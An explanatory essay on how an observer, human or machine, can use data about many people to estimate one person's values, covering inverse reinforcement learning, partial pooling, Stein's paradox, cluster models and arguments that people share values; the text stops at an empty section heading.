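# Using other people's data to learn one person's values

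## What does it mean to learn a person's values, and where do other people come in?

Learning a person's values means working out from their actions and words what they care about and how they rank the outcomes open to them. Friends do this when they choose a present, and doctors do it when they suggest a treatment. Computer scientists have spent more than two decades trying to make machines do it. The observer usually has little evidence about the person in question but a lot about other people. If people largely value the same things, the evidence about others should help.

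"Values" has a wider meaning in this research than in ordinary talk. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that value, in the technical sense, measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". The term therefore covers a dislike of a particular food as well as moral convictions.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects that the technical sense treats a preference as a black box that turns situations into choices. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In one test of self-control, children receive the treats on whichever tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds who understand the rule often point at the bigger pile anyway, and an observer who inferred their preferences from this choice would conclude that they want fewer treats. Most work on learning values still uses the technical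 sense because it makes calculation possible.

### Reading values off choices

Ana can get to work on foot, by bus or by car. A reward function, which economists call a utility function, gives each outcome a number for how much a person wants it. Ana's might give 3 to the walk, 2 to the bus and 0 to the car. Nobody can see those numbers, perhaps not even Ana, but an observer can see that she set off on foot on Monday. This is a demonstration, a record of what someone did in a situation, used as evidence of what they want. The observer can also ask whether she would rather take the bus or the car. Her answer is a comparison, a choice of the better of two options.

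Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, given an assumption about how wants lead to actions. (In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine looks for behaviour that scores well on it.) Learning a reward function has an advantage over simply copying what Ana does. As *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out, a reward function is a compact summary of preferences that remains useful when the setting changes somewhat. If the river path floods, we can't predict what Ana will do next from a log of her walks, but we could still rank her remaining options by how much she cares about exercise, time and money.

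*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations and comparisons as the same sort of evidence, a choice from a set of options. The set is explicit and has two members in a comparison, but in a demonstration it is implicit and contains everything the person could have done, so a single demonstration usually rules out more reward functions. In the paper's example, a robot must cross a room with a rug in it. A person who compares two paths to the goal, one over the rug and one around it, reveals something about rugs but nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A person who demonstrates a whole path also reveals that the goal is worth reaching. However, the observer has to guess which options the person had. If Ana's car is at the garage, she could not have driven on Monday, so her walk that day is no evidence about how she feels about driving.

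People do not always pick the option they value most, so the observer also needs a model of noisy choice. The usual one makes the probability of an option rise with the exponential of its value:

P(choose c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r is the reward function, the sum runs over all the options c′, and β measures how reliably the person picks what they value most. With β at 1, Ana walks on about 71% of mornings, takes the bus on 26% and drives on fewer than 4%. With β at 3 she walks on 95%. With β at 0 she picks at random.

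When there are only two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry rule, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which developers of AI systems now use to learn from comparisons:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

with β set to 1. This is a logistic function of the difference in value. Ana prefers the bus to the car by 2 points and says so 88% of the time; she prefers the walk to the bus by 1 point and says so 73% of the time. Between two options she values equally she flips a coin. Only differences enter either formula, so adding 10 to every one of Ana's numbers changes nothing an observer could see. Nor does doubling all the numbers while halving β: on this evidence a person with strong wants and erratic choices looks exactly like a person with mild wants and steady ones.

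### Why one person's record is too little

Records of individual preferences are short. PRISM, a widely used collection of people's judgements of AI replies to value-laden questions, covers 1,500 people in 75 countries. For *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), Eldagla, Rane and colleagues set aside part of PRISM to test predictions. The median person in that part contributed 15 comparisons, and nobody contributed more than 32. *PerSPL* (2026), which proposes a method for modelling individual users, describes rival designs that use few parameters per person so that tens of comparisons are enough.

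They are also noisy. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On questions that divided the participants, people departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time. On the uncontroversial questions in the larger of the two studies, they gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. The samples were small (30 and 82 people recruited online), but each person answered hundreds of questions.

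The choice formulas roughly predict this noise in close calls, since a small difference in value makes the choice nearly a coin toss. But some of the inconsistency may not be noise. Boerstler and colleagues also found that statistical models fitted to different sessions of the same person made significantly different predictions, which they took as a sign that some people may change how they decide from day to day.

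Records of a person's behaviour can also cover too little to reveal their values. A year of Ana's commutes, for example, contains nothing about what she would want from a surgeon. *Data for IRL*, a summary of a research project on what such learning requires, says that behaviour will not reveal values when the records are too short, when they leave out features that matter, or when people act on false beliefs the observer doesn't know about.

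The last difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Ana's walks could come from a love of exercise, a wish to save the fare or a strong dislike of crowds. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy and made it a central problem of the field. In the extreme case, a reward function that gives every outcome zero makes any behaviour optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions remain indistinguishable under several kinds of evidence, even with infinite data.

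Someone who only wants to predict Ana's next ordinary Monday can ignore the ambiguity, because every candidate reward function gives the same prediction. It matters when the observer applies the inferred reward function to a new situation, which was the main reason for inferring one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) reports that researchers ran into the problem this way, and that one response has been to gather demonstrations from several environments or several demonstrators.

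Observing a person in varied situations does help identify their values. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win, or want Bob and expect to lose to him. Her response to Bob's flirting, or what she confesses to a friend, would normally show which. But Armstrong argues that this evidence settles the question only for an observer who already assumes a good deal about how people work. The observer's confidence about Alice therefore rests partly on knowledge of other people.

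### A prior from everyone, refined for one

Russell stated the general claim in a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. He described a form of inverse reinforcement learning that starts from a prior (what the learner expects of a person before seeing any data about them) and updates it with evidence. People do this without noticing. Someone who sees a stranger press buttons at a cash machine and take the notes sees a person getting money out. If the stranger steps back and does it again, the observer starts to wonder why, then sees a camera crew across the street and realizes the stranger is acting in a film.

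Russell suggested that machines could build "a general prior about human preferences" from the mass of evidence people have left behind, including novels, which show characters making choices and sometimes explain why. The machines would then refine that prior for each individual. For example, a machine might learn that someone is a vegan and voted for Trump, and would have to account for both facts together.

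Such a prior can change what an observer concludes from the same choice. Suppose Ana walks either because she enjoys it or because she is saving the fare, and one day the bus is free. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance she still walks if she enjoys it, and a 20% chance if she is saving money. An observer who initially thought the two motives equally likely and sees her walk that day should now put 78% on enjoyment. An observer who has learned that nine in ten people on the river path are there to save the fare should put only 28% on it. If Ana walks on two more free-bus days, the second observer's estimate should rise to 58% and then to 83%.

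The prior dominates early and matters less as Ana's own record grows, provided that record includes days when the two explanations predict different choices. If the bus is never free, her walks fit both explanations equally well, and the observer's opinion of her motives remains the one drawn from the neighbours' data. Other people's data therefore have the most influence where Ana's own behaviour can't correct them.

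Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, made a more ambitious suggestion in the discussion of Armstrong's post. If five people deal with one another closely, much of what moves one of them may be a mental simulation of the other four. It could therefore be easier, in principle, to watch the whole group and learn some "human universals" and some "human specifics" than to learn one person's values from their actions alone. Kulveit compared this to meta-learning, in which an algorithm practises on many tasks until it finds a starting point from which it can learn a new task with only a few examples. Russell treats other people as a source of extra data, while Kulveit also treats them as part of what the observer has to explain. For example, Ana may take the bus on Fridays because she thinks a colleague would like the company.

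Neither remark came with a reported test, but researchers have since built working versions of both ideas. For instance, Eldagla and colleagues write each user's weights as w = w̄ + δ, where w̄ is common to the population and δ is that user's difference from w̄. Setting δ to zero leaves a model of people in general.

### Four things "shared" can mean

How much an observer may borrow depends on what people have in common, and the phrase "shared values" covers several different things.

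People may value the same things. Nearly everyone cares about health, money, sleep and company. If so, an observer can use what other people value to decide which aspects of Ana's commute to consider, such as time, cost and exercise, and mostly ignore unlikely ones, such as wear on her shoes. This considerably shrinks the set of candidate reward functions, but it doesn't show how Ana trades one thing she values against another.

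They may also rank those things in the same order. Then the observer can borrow an actual answer when two values conflict and the stakes are similar, which matters a lot if Ana is unconscious and somebody has to choose for her. Even people with the same ranking may differ in how much of one thing they would give up for another. Two people who both rank health above money can disagree about whether a slightly healthier commute is worth £200 a month.

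People may instead share the underlying dimensions and differ in the weights. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which every option has a position on a common set of dimensions, every person has their own weights, and a person's reward for the option is the weighted sum. This allows for flat disagreement, since Eldagla and colleagues permit negative weights, so that one user can reward what another penalises. The observer may borrow the set of dimensions from other people and use the spread of weights in the population as a prior, but has to learn the person's own weights from that person. Sharing dimensions can still greatly reduce how much must be learned about each person. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiments, a language model represents each reply as 4,096 numbers, and with eight shared dimensions only eight weights per user remain to be learned.

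Finally, people may share the form of a value but differ in its object. For example, each parent favours their own child. If an observer averaged a thousand parents' preferences among all their children, the result would show no favourite and describe none of the parents. The observer can use the general pattern that parents favour their own child, but must still find out which child is Ana's. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2017) build a related model of moral learning that combines an abstract method for weighing one person's welfare against another's with inference from what other people do and judge.

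Arguments for pooling tend to be most persuasive about the checklist, because that is where it's easiest to believe that people agree. But we can learn very little about what Ana would give up for her health from evidence that everybody values health.

### Inferring one person's wants is not taking a vote

Estimating what Ana wants from many people's choices is inference, and it succeeds if the estimate matches Ana's own preferences. Combining many people's wants to decide what should happen to all of them is aggregation, and the decision can be fair even if Ana hates it. Russell separates the two in the passages that Gardels prints. He says machines should learn to predict which life each person would prefer, with billions of separate models if need be. He turns to trade-offs, such as a sum of everyone's utility, only when an action affects people whose preferences conflict. The question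 of what other people's data reveal about one person comes before any such sum.

A careless method meant to infer one person's values can end up aggregating several people's. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers formal replies and another prefers casual ones. A single reward function fitted to both users' comparisons, with no record of who made each one, scores the two styles about equally and suits neither user.

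Group averages have the same limitation even when researchers set out to learn the average. Oliveira et al. (2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to how members of two cultural groups helped others in an online game, and showed that a machine could learn a group's average level of altruism and generalize it to new scenarios. For a member who helps much more or less than average, the result is at best a prior.

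## How can other people's choices sharpen an estimate of one person's values?

Suppose an observer wants to know how much Ana cares about exercise, and has two answers from her and thousands from strangers. Statisticians have a standard way of combining her answers with the strangers' average, which avoids both wasting most of the evidence and ignoring Ana. In a simple case, we can work out exactly how much the strangers' answers improve the estimate, when they stop helping, and which people's estimates they make worse.

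### How far to trust the average

Let a single number, Ana's weight, stand for how much she cares about exercise. Across the population, true weights vary around a mean m with variance T, the between-person variance. Each answer Ana gives equals her true weight plus noise with variance S, so the average of her n answers, x, has an error variance of s = S/n. (Real answers are more often choices than numbers. That complicates the arithmetic but leaves the reasoning much the same.)

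No pooling means using x and ignoring everyone else. Complete pooling means using m, as if everyone were identical. Partial pooling is a mixture:

estimate = w · x + (1 − w) · m.

This estimate contains a fraction w of the noise in Ana's answers and a fraction 1 − w of her distance from the population mean. Those two errors are unrelated, so the expected squared error is w²s + (1 − w)²T. It is smallest at

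w = T / (T + s),

where it equals Ts/(T + s). That is always less than s, the error of no pooling, and less than T, the error of complete pooling. If both the weights and the noise follow normal curves, Bayes' rule gives the same estimate, and no other method has a lower expected squared error. A hierarchical model extends the calculation to many weights and many people at once. It treats each person's values as a draw from a population distribution, and learns that distribution from the data too.

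Here are the expected squared errors when T = 1 and S = 4:

| Answers from Ana | Share on her own answers (w) | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 33% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 71% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 91% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

After Ana has given two answers, the population average estimates her values better than her own answers do, and combining the two works better still. After she has given 40, other people's data barely changes the estimate.

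Partial pooling gives the same result as adding S/T imaginary answers to Ana's record, all equal to m. Here S/T is 4, so the strangers' data counts as much as four answers from Ana. It never counts for more than that, however many strangers there are, because adding strangers only makes the estimates of m and T more precise. In a more uniform population, with T at 0.1, their data would count as much as 40 of her answers, and in a more varied one, with T at 4, it would count as much as one.

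All of this assumes that noise averages out. If people share a mistake about values, averaging their data leaves that mistake in m.

The less data there is about a person, the further the estimate of their values should move toward the average. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) shows this with rates of the infection toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador. The highest measured rate was 0.293, on a scale where 0 is the expected rate, but that measurement was so noisy that the pooled estimate was only 0.035. The second-highest rate, 0.214, was measured much more precisely, and its estimate fell only to 0.192. Similarly, someone who sounds fanatical about exercise after one answer may well be less keen than someone who sounds enthusiastic after fifty.

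### People the average misleads

The errors in the table are averages over everybody. For a person whose true weight lies a distance d from the mean, the expected squared error of partial pooling is w²s + (1 − w)²d². Some algebra shows that this exceeds s, the error from using the person's own answers alone, once

d² > 2T + s.

With two answers and the numbers above, the break-even distance is 2, which is two standard deviations from the mean because T is 1. If weights follow a normal curve, about 5% of people lie further out. Partial pooling cuts the expected squared error from 2 to 0.22 for someone exactly at the mean, but raises it to 4.2 for someone three standard deviations away.

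More answers from each person reduce the harm from using other people's data, but not the number of people harmed. With 40 answers, the break-even distance falls to 1.45 standard deviations, and about 15% of people lie beyond it. For a person at three standard deviations, the error is only slightly larger, at 0.16 with other people's data and 0.10 without it. The serious harm therefore falls on unusual people about whom the observer knows little.

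The observer cannot exempt exercise enthusiasts from this pull toward the mean. If Ana's two answers average 3 points above the mean, she may be an enthusiast or she may have answered on a good day. Given T and s, the best guess for her true weight is only 1 point above the mean, because most people who give such answers are not enthusiasts.

### Stein's paradox

So far the argument has assumed that people's weights scatter around a common mean. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein proved a result that doesn't require this. If three or more quantities are each measured separately, with normal noise of the same known size, pulling all the measurements toward a common point lowers the expected total squared error. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, trace the theory that grew from this result and note that the improvement holds for every possible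 set of true values and that the point can be any constant.

The rule moves the measurements less when they lie farther from the chosen point overall. The version Stein published with Willard James multiplies each measurement's distance from that point by 1 − (k − 2)/V, where k is the number of quantities and V is the sum of the measurements' squared distances from the point, in units of the noise variance. If the point is a bad choice, V is large and the measurements barely move.

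Efron and Morris (1977) explained the result to general readers in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics*, using baseball. They took the batting averages of 18 major-league players over their first 45 official at-bats of the 1970 season and predicted each player's average for the rest of the season. The same data appear in the 1975 paper. Pulling each estimate toward the group average cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and brought the estimate closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players.

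The philosophers Vassend, Sober and Fitelson stress in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that the theorem would hold even if the quantities had nothing to do with one another. They repeat an example in which a statistician adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. If 40% of the sampled cars are foreign, the rule pulls the estimate toward the overall average of about 27%. If the statistician instead records the 60% that are domestic, the rule pulls that estimate toward 27% as well. The two estimates contradict each other, but in both cases the rule lowers the expected total error over the 19 quantities.

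I take this to mean that Stein's theorem alone gives no reason to think that strangers' tastes carry information about Ana's. The theorem guarantees a lower total expected error across everyone, but the estimate for Ana may get worse. Vassend and colleagues show that the total gain is large when people's true values are close together and small when they are far apart, so whether pooling is worthwhile still depends on how alike people are.

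Pooling made the estimate worse for one player in the baseball data, Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris included because he was an unusually good hitter. He started at .400, the pooled estimate for him was .290, and he finished at .346, so pooling overcorrected, and its estimate was slightly further from the truth than his own early record. Efron and Morris calculate that, in the worst case, a single player's expected squared error under Stein's rule with 18 players could be 4.6 times what his own record would give.

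Efron and Morris had earlier proposed compromise rules that cap how far a pooled estimate may move from the individual's own data. One such cap lowers the worst-case figure from 4.6 to about 1.5 while keeping 80% of the overall savings. A cap improves estimates for people whose unusual record is accurate, but worsens them for people whose unusual record is a fluke. With this cap, Clemente's estimate becomes .351, very close to the truth. Thurman Munson began at .178 and finished at .316. Full pooling would have moved his estimate to .244, but the cap stopped it at .218.

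### Measuring how much people agree

The observer can estimate T from other people's answers. Suppose 100 people each answer two questions about exercise. How much each person's two answers differ shows how noisy answers are. Say S = 4, so s = 2. The 100 personal averages vary because of both noise and real differences between people, so their variance should be T + s. If that variance is 3, T is about 1. If it is 2, noise explains all of it, and the observer should treat everyone as alike. If it is 12, T is about 10, and each person's own answers should get 83% of the weight, even though there are only two of them.

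Partial pooling uses the data to estimate how similar people are, rather than assuming it. In the baseball data, the players' averages varied only slightly more than they would have from luck alone. Efron and Morris estimated that the spread in true ability was about half the spread luck produces over 45 at-bats, so their rule put 79% of the weight on the group average. If the players had differed more, the same rule would have kept each estimate closer to the player's own record.

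The observer usually needs several answers per person to separate T from S. With one answer each, a total variance of 5 could mean T = 1 and S = 4, or T = 4 and S = 1. Ana's answer should get 20% of the weight in the first case and 80% in the second, and adding more people with one answer each would not show which case is true, at least in this simple model. Allenby and Rossi, in *Hierarchical Bayes Model*, a handbook chapter on marketing research, point out that marketing data often contain several responses per person, which lets a model separate how each person behaves from how people differ. Baseball was an easier case because the size of luck in 45 at-bats can be calculated from probability theory.

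It also takes more than a handful of people. If the observer knows m and estimates T from k people, a result in the 1975 paper implies that the observer gets (k − 2)/k of the reduction in error that knowing T would bring, which is 60% with five people and 98% with a hundred. Efron (2010) remarks in *Rejoinder*, in an example about a physicist's twins, that we would think differently of a doctor's general figure for twins if it came from just three previous sets, two of them fraternal.

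Assuming that people agree can be worse than having no information about other people. Suppose the true T is 4 but the observer assumes it is 0.1, perhaps because they believe everyone wants the same things deep down. With two answers from Ana and S = 4, the observer's expected squared error is 3.6. It would be 2 using only her answers, and 1.3 using partial pooling with the right T.

Finally, the observer should have no known reason to think Ana differs from the people in the data. Efron and Morris had such a reason with Clemente, who had hit exceptionally well in other years. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, the computer scientists Chajewska and Koller (2013) mention another reason from health research: people who have lived through an outcome tend to rate it higher than people who only imagine it. If Ana uses a wheelchair, the observer should not base the initial estimate of her values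 on the average rating that non-users give to life in a wheelchair.

The obvious fix is to replace m with the average for people like Ana, but somebody has to decide who counts as like her. She is a commuter, a woman of a certain age and a resident of a certain town, and each description gives a different group and possibly a different mean. A narrower group may resemble her more but contains fewer people. *On The Problem of Relevance in Statistical Inference* (2020) calls this general difficulty the relevance problem and says that practical statisticians have long neglected it. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (2010), the lecture to which Efron's rejoinder belongs, says that methods that estimate the prior from the data have seemed promising for over 50 years without forming a coherent theory. In the rejoinder, Efron calls relying entirely on direct evidence "an unaffordable luxury in large-scale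 data analyses", but also warns that indirect evidence can be dangerous.

### What one answer reveals about another value

Data about other people can help estimate one person's values even where people disagree widely, because values are correlated. People who care a lot about exercise, for example, may also tend to care a lot about being outdoors. An observer who has learned this pattern from strangers can use Ana's answers about exercise to estimate how much she cares about being outdoors.

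Suppose people differ a great deal on both, with T = 4 for each, and that the two weights have a correlation of 0.8, so that their covariance is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Ana has answered four questions about exercise and none about the outdoors. With S = 4, her exercise average has an error variance of 1. It lies 3 points above the population mean. Then:

- her estimated weight on exercise is 4/(4 + 1) × 3 = 2.4 points above the mean;
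- her estimated weight on the outdoors is 3.2/(4 + 1) × 3 = 1.9 points above the mean.

Without the pattern, the observer's best guess about the outdoors would be the population mean, with an expected squared error of 4. With it, the error falls to 4 − 3.2²/5, or about 1.95. Asking Ana one direct question about the outdoors would have reduced the error by roughly as much as her four answers about exercise did. An equally strong negative correlation would reduce the error by the same amount, but would put the estimate 1.9 points below the mean.

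Exercise and the outdoors are not perfectly correlated, so even if Ana answered a thousand questions about exercise, the error in the estimate for the outdoors could not fall below 4 × (1 − 0.8²) = 1.44. To reduce it further, the observer has to ask her about the outdoors. If the two were uncorrelated, her answers about exercise would not improve the estimate for the outdoors at all.

I think learning which choices tend to go together is a more promising use of other people's data than averaging, because it doesn't depend on people agreeing. These patterns can be informative even when hardly anyone is near the average, which would make the average itself uninformative. Models with shared dimensions and personal weights also use such patterns.

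The patterns are harder to learn than the averages, though. With 12 weights there are 12 means but 66 correlations, and only people who have answered questions about both values in a pair give direct evidence about their correlation. A person can also have an unusual combination of values even if each value is common. Suppose someone is one standard deviation above average on exercise and one below on the outdoors, as a person who likes indoor gyms might be. About a third of people are at least that far from the mean on either value alone, so neither would look unusual by itself. But if the two values have a correlation of 0.8, fewer than one person in 500 has so wide a gap between them. An observer who saw that she loves exercise would wrongly expect her to love the outdoors too.

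### Groups of similar people

A single mean and variance describe some populations badly. Suppose half of all people put a weight of +2 on living in a big city and the other half put −2. The mean is 0 and T is 4. Ana gives two answers with an average of 1, so s = 2. The partial-pooling formula estimates her weight at 0.67, a value that nobody holds. An observer who knows about the two groups can instead estimate which group Ana belongs to. Her answers are about seven times as probable if her weight is +2 as if it is −2, so there is an 88% chance that it is +2.

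Models of this kind are called finite mixtures or cluster models. They determine which people to pull Ana's estimate toward, instead of how far to pull it toward everyone. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem (2013)* applies this approach to medical decisions by finding clusters in a database of earlier people's utility functions, then placing a new person in one of them. This takes far fewer and simpler questions than working out a whole utility function. The test used a small database about prenatal diagnosis, and the paper describes the results only as promising.

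Chajewska and Koller combined clusters with partial pooling, so people within a cluster could still differ. Their data came from 51 women at a prenatal clinic in San Francisco who had rated 22 possible outcomes by two methods. For both sets of ratings, a model with three clusters fitted best, and models with several clusters did substantially better than models with one. But three was the largest number they tried, so the data may have supported more. They also caution that the sample was too small to show the true structure of the women's preferences.

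Researchers disagree about whether people come in types. Allenby and Rossi say that in dozens of marketing studies, a continuous spread of preferences fit the data better than a few clusters did, and that researchers often wrongly claim to have found a small number of uniform groups. Several clusters fit the clinic data better than one, but each cluster had its own spread. The two findings are compatible because people could fall into clusters without everyone in a cluster having the same preferences.

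### Early use in clinics and market research

Both clinical papers date from around 2000, though they went online in 2013. Chajewska and Koller write that decision theory at the time did not allow for uncertainty about a person's utility function. An analyst had to get the whole function from that person and could not use what earlier people had said.

Prenatal testing shows why it is hard to ask one person to value every possible outcome. Each outcome combines the test, the health of the fetus, a possible loss of the pregnancy, what the parents know and whether a later pregnancy succeeds. These make 108 combinations, or 66 after simplifying and removing very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, so a full set would take more than six hours. Practitioners also told the researchers that inconsistent answers became much more common after the first few questions.

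Chajewska and Koller proposed treating a new patient's utilities as unknown quantities with a probability distribution learned from earlier patients. Each answer then updates the estimates for outcomes the patient has not yet considered. The analyst can choose the most informative question and stop when the remaining uncertainty no longer matters. The population model can also smooth out noisy answers, or flag a patient whose answers look very unusual so that the interviewer can ask more questions. This is useful because additional answers reduce the harm that pooling does to unusual people. The paper tested the smoothing only on simulated people, where it reduced the error. The data from real women showed which model fitted best, but not whether anyone's estimate improved.

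Market researchers had the same problem with less at stake. In conjoint analysis, people rate or choose among products that differ in several features, and the analyst infers how much each person values each feature. Allenby and Rossi report that respondents often tire after 15 to 20 answers, and that for most products few customers have more than 20 recorded purchases. In 1994, researchers began to estimate each customer's preferences from that customer's answers together with the distribution of everyone's answers. These Bayesian calculations had been impractical until Markov chain Monte Carlo made it possible to approximate them with repeated random draws.

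*Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* (Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues, 1996) is an early paper on recovering the differences between customers from shortened questionnaires. An analyst who asks a person fewer questions than there are weights to estimate cannot find a unique answer from that person's data alone. A hierarchical model can still produce an estimate, because it uses the population distribution to fill in what the person has not said. How much it should fill in is partly a modelling choice. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation* also pulls individual estimates toward a population mean, but it sets the amount by a different method and gets different accuracy as a result.

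*Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* (Andrews, Ansari and Currim, 2002) gives the clearest comparison of the options. The researchers simulated populations of 150 consumers, gave each consumer 12 feature weights and a baseline, and generated noisy ratings of 18 or 27 products. Because they had chosen the weights themselves, they could measure how far off each method's estimates were. In 128 populations made of two or three groups, the typical error in an individual's weights was 0.78 with the person's own data alone, 1.13 when the model treated everyone as identical, 0.33 with a hierarchical model and 0.30 with a cluster model. Using only the person's own data fit the ratings already collected best, but much of what it fitted was noise.

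In the 16 populations with a single group, where people differed much less, treating everyone as identical gave an error of 0.27, compared with 0.46 when using only the person's own data. The simple formulas predict this reversal when T is small. One version of the hierarchical model had a lower error than either, at 0.21.

The hierarchical model in these tests assumed one population with one peak, but it did about as well as the cluster model on populations that Andrews and colleagues had built from separate groups. The cluster model did better when the ratings were noisy or the groups were far apart. However, it estimates a person's weights by averaging the centres of the clusters, so it cannot place anyone outside the range of those centres. The true weights spanned a range of 3.2 on average, compared with 2.9 for the hierarchical estimates and 2.0 for the cluster estimates.

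## Why expect people to share values, and must an interpreter assume that they do?

An observer with enough data can measure how alike people's values are, but several writers have given reasons to expect agreement before measuring it. One is that everyone inherits much the same brain, and another is that what looks like a difference in taste may be a difference in circumstances. Some philosophers go further and argue that nobody could work out what another person wants without first assuming some agreement.

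### The same evolved brain

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues from genetics that complex adaptations are universal in any sexually reproducing species. Birds of one species may differ in how smooth their feathers are, for example, but they all have wings. A complex organ needs many genes that work together, and these genes have to spread through a population one at a time. If gene B is useful only to animals that also have gene A, natural selection will hardly favour B until A is common. Suppose an organ needs six genes and one person in ten carries each of them. Only one person in a million has all six, so the genes bring almost no advantage and do not spread.

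The same reasoning applies to the brain, including the parts that produce emotion. Yudkowsky says nobody would be surprised if a newly discovered tribe told stories, made promises and felt sexual jealousy. He adds that people in every known culture show joy, fear and disgust with the same facial expressions. He makes one exception for men and women, who may differ in emotional makeup where evolution has pushed the two sexes in opposite directions.

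One reader of the post replied that selection can keep several variants of a gene if each is an advantage only while rare. In *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, Sotala reports Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's argument that small genetic changes can spread fast and have powerful effects, even if there has been too little time for new complex adaptations to evolve.

Even if the genetic argument succeeds, it covers only the psychological mechanisms that people share, and the strength of those mechanisms can still vary. How much Ana cares about exercise compared with money is more like a difference in strength than the presence or absence of a mechanism. People may be nearly identical compared with all the minds that could exist, but that doesn't help the observer predict Ana. The observer needs to know whether people differ enough to make different choices, and a small difference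 in how much they value exercise and money can decide whether someone walks or takes the bus.

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposes using shared biology as a prior for machines that learn values. It divides human values into what people share with other mammals, what human cognition adds, and what several thousand years of society and culture add. For the mammalian part, it adopts seven emotional systems described by Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. A machine that started from this list would predict that a small child will be distressed when separated from its parents, even without data on families. A follow-up, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), adds specifically human elaborations such as storytelling and gift giving.

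Sarma and Hay expect a machine with a better prior to need fewer examples, and therefore to do less harm while it learns. They suggest applying inverse reinforcement learning to videos of people and of other mammals and comparing the results, but they report no such test.

They also suggest that many apparent conflicts of value are really conflicts between positions. In their example, one friend wants Indian food because they want something spicy, and the other wants Italian because they want noodles, so a Thai restaurant suits both. People who disagree about what to do may therefore have compatible values. However, the friends still don't have the same values, and an observer who knew that one wanted noodles would be wrong to conclude that the other did too.

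A shared mechanism can also produce different values in different surroundings. Suppose two children have the same fear system and a dog bites one of them. Years later, the bitten child avoids dogs and the other wants one. Sarma and Hay themselves say that much of what we call values comes from history and culture, and that people may follow different norms in a war zone than in a rich country at peace. So a shared mechanism doesn't clearly limit how much people's values differ. But someone who understood the mechanism and knew about the bite might have predicted how the two children would differ.

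### The same tastes in different circumstances

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) turn this kind of explanation into a research method. They propose treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. In their view, when two people behave differently, an economist should look for differences in prices, incomes and past experience, and never attribute the behavior to different tastes.

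To make this work, Stigler and Becker describe households as combining goods with time and skill to produce the things they care about, such as the enjoyment of music. In their theory, someone who has listened to a lot of music gets more enjoyment from each further hour.

Suppose Ana and a colleague each have ten free hours a week. For both of them, satisfaction is the square root of their enjoyment of music plus the square root of their enjoyment of everything else, and an hour of anything else gives one unit of enjoyment. If an hour of music also gives the colleague one unit, he does best to spend five hours on it. If years of listening have raised Ana's return to four units an hour, she does best to spend eight. An observer who saw only the hours would conclude that she had a stronger taste for music, but the two have exactly the same utility function. (With a different function, in which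 enjoyment of music satisfies people sooner, greater skill could reduce the hours.)

Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction by proposing that each dose reduces the euphoria later doses produce, so a person who is unwilling to accept much less euphoria uses more heroin. On their account, older people keep to their customs because they have built up skills that suit the old ways and have fewer years to benefit from learning new ones. They also argue that advertising changes what people believe a product will do for them without changing their underlying tastes.

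Stigler and Becker say that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and that economists should choose between the two views of taste by which gives more useful results. The thesis is therefore a policy for research, and it isn't evidence of how alike people are. An economist could redescribe almost any difference in taste as a difference in accumulated skill.

Redescribing Ana as having the same deepest tastes as everyone else helps someone predict her only if they can find out about her past. Suppose the between-person variance T is 4 and past experience accounts for three-quarters of it. For an observer who knows Ana's history, the remaining variance is 1. With two answers from her and a noise variance S of 4, partial pooling then has an expected squared error of 0.67, compared with 1.33 for an observer who doesn't know her history.

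Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, used Stigler and Becker's framework in a field experiment that randomly changed people's opportunities. They measured competitiveness, confidence and attitudes to risk, and found considerable differences between individuals. Stigler and Becker could attribute these differences to the participants' pasts, so the findings don't refute them, but anyone making predictions would still have to account for the differences.

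### Causes of preferences and objects of preferences

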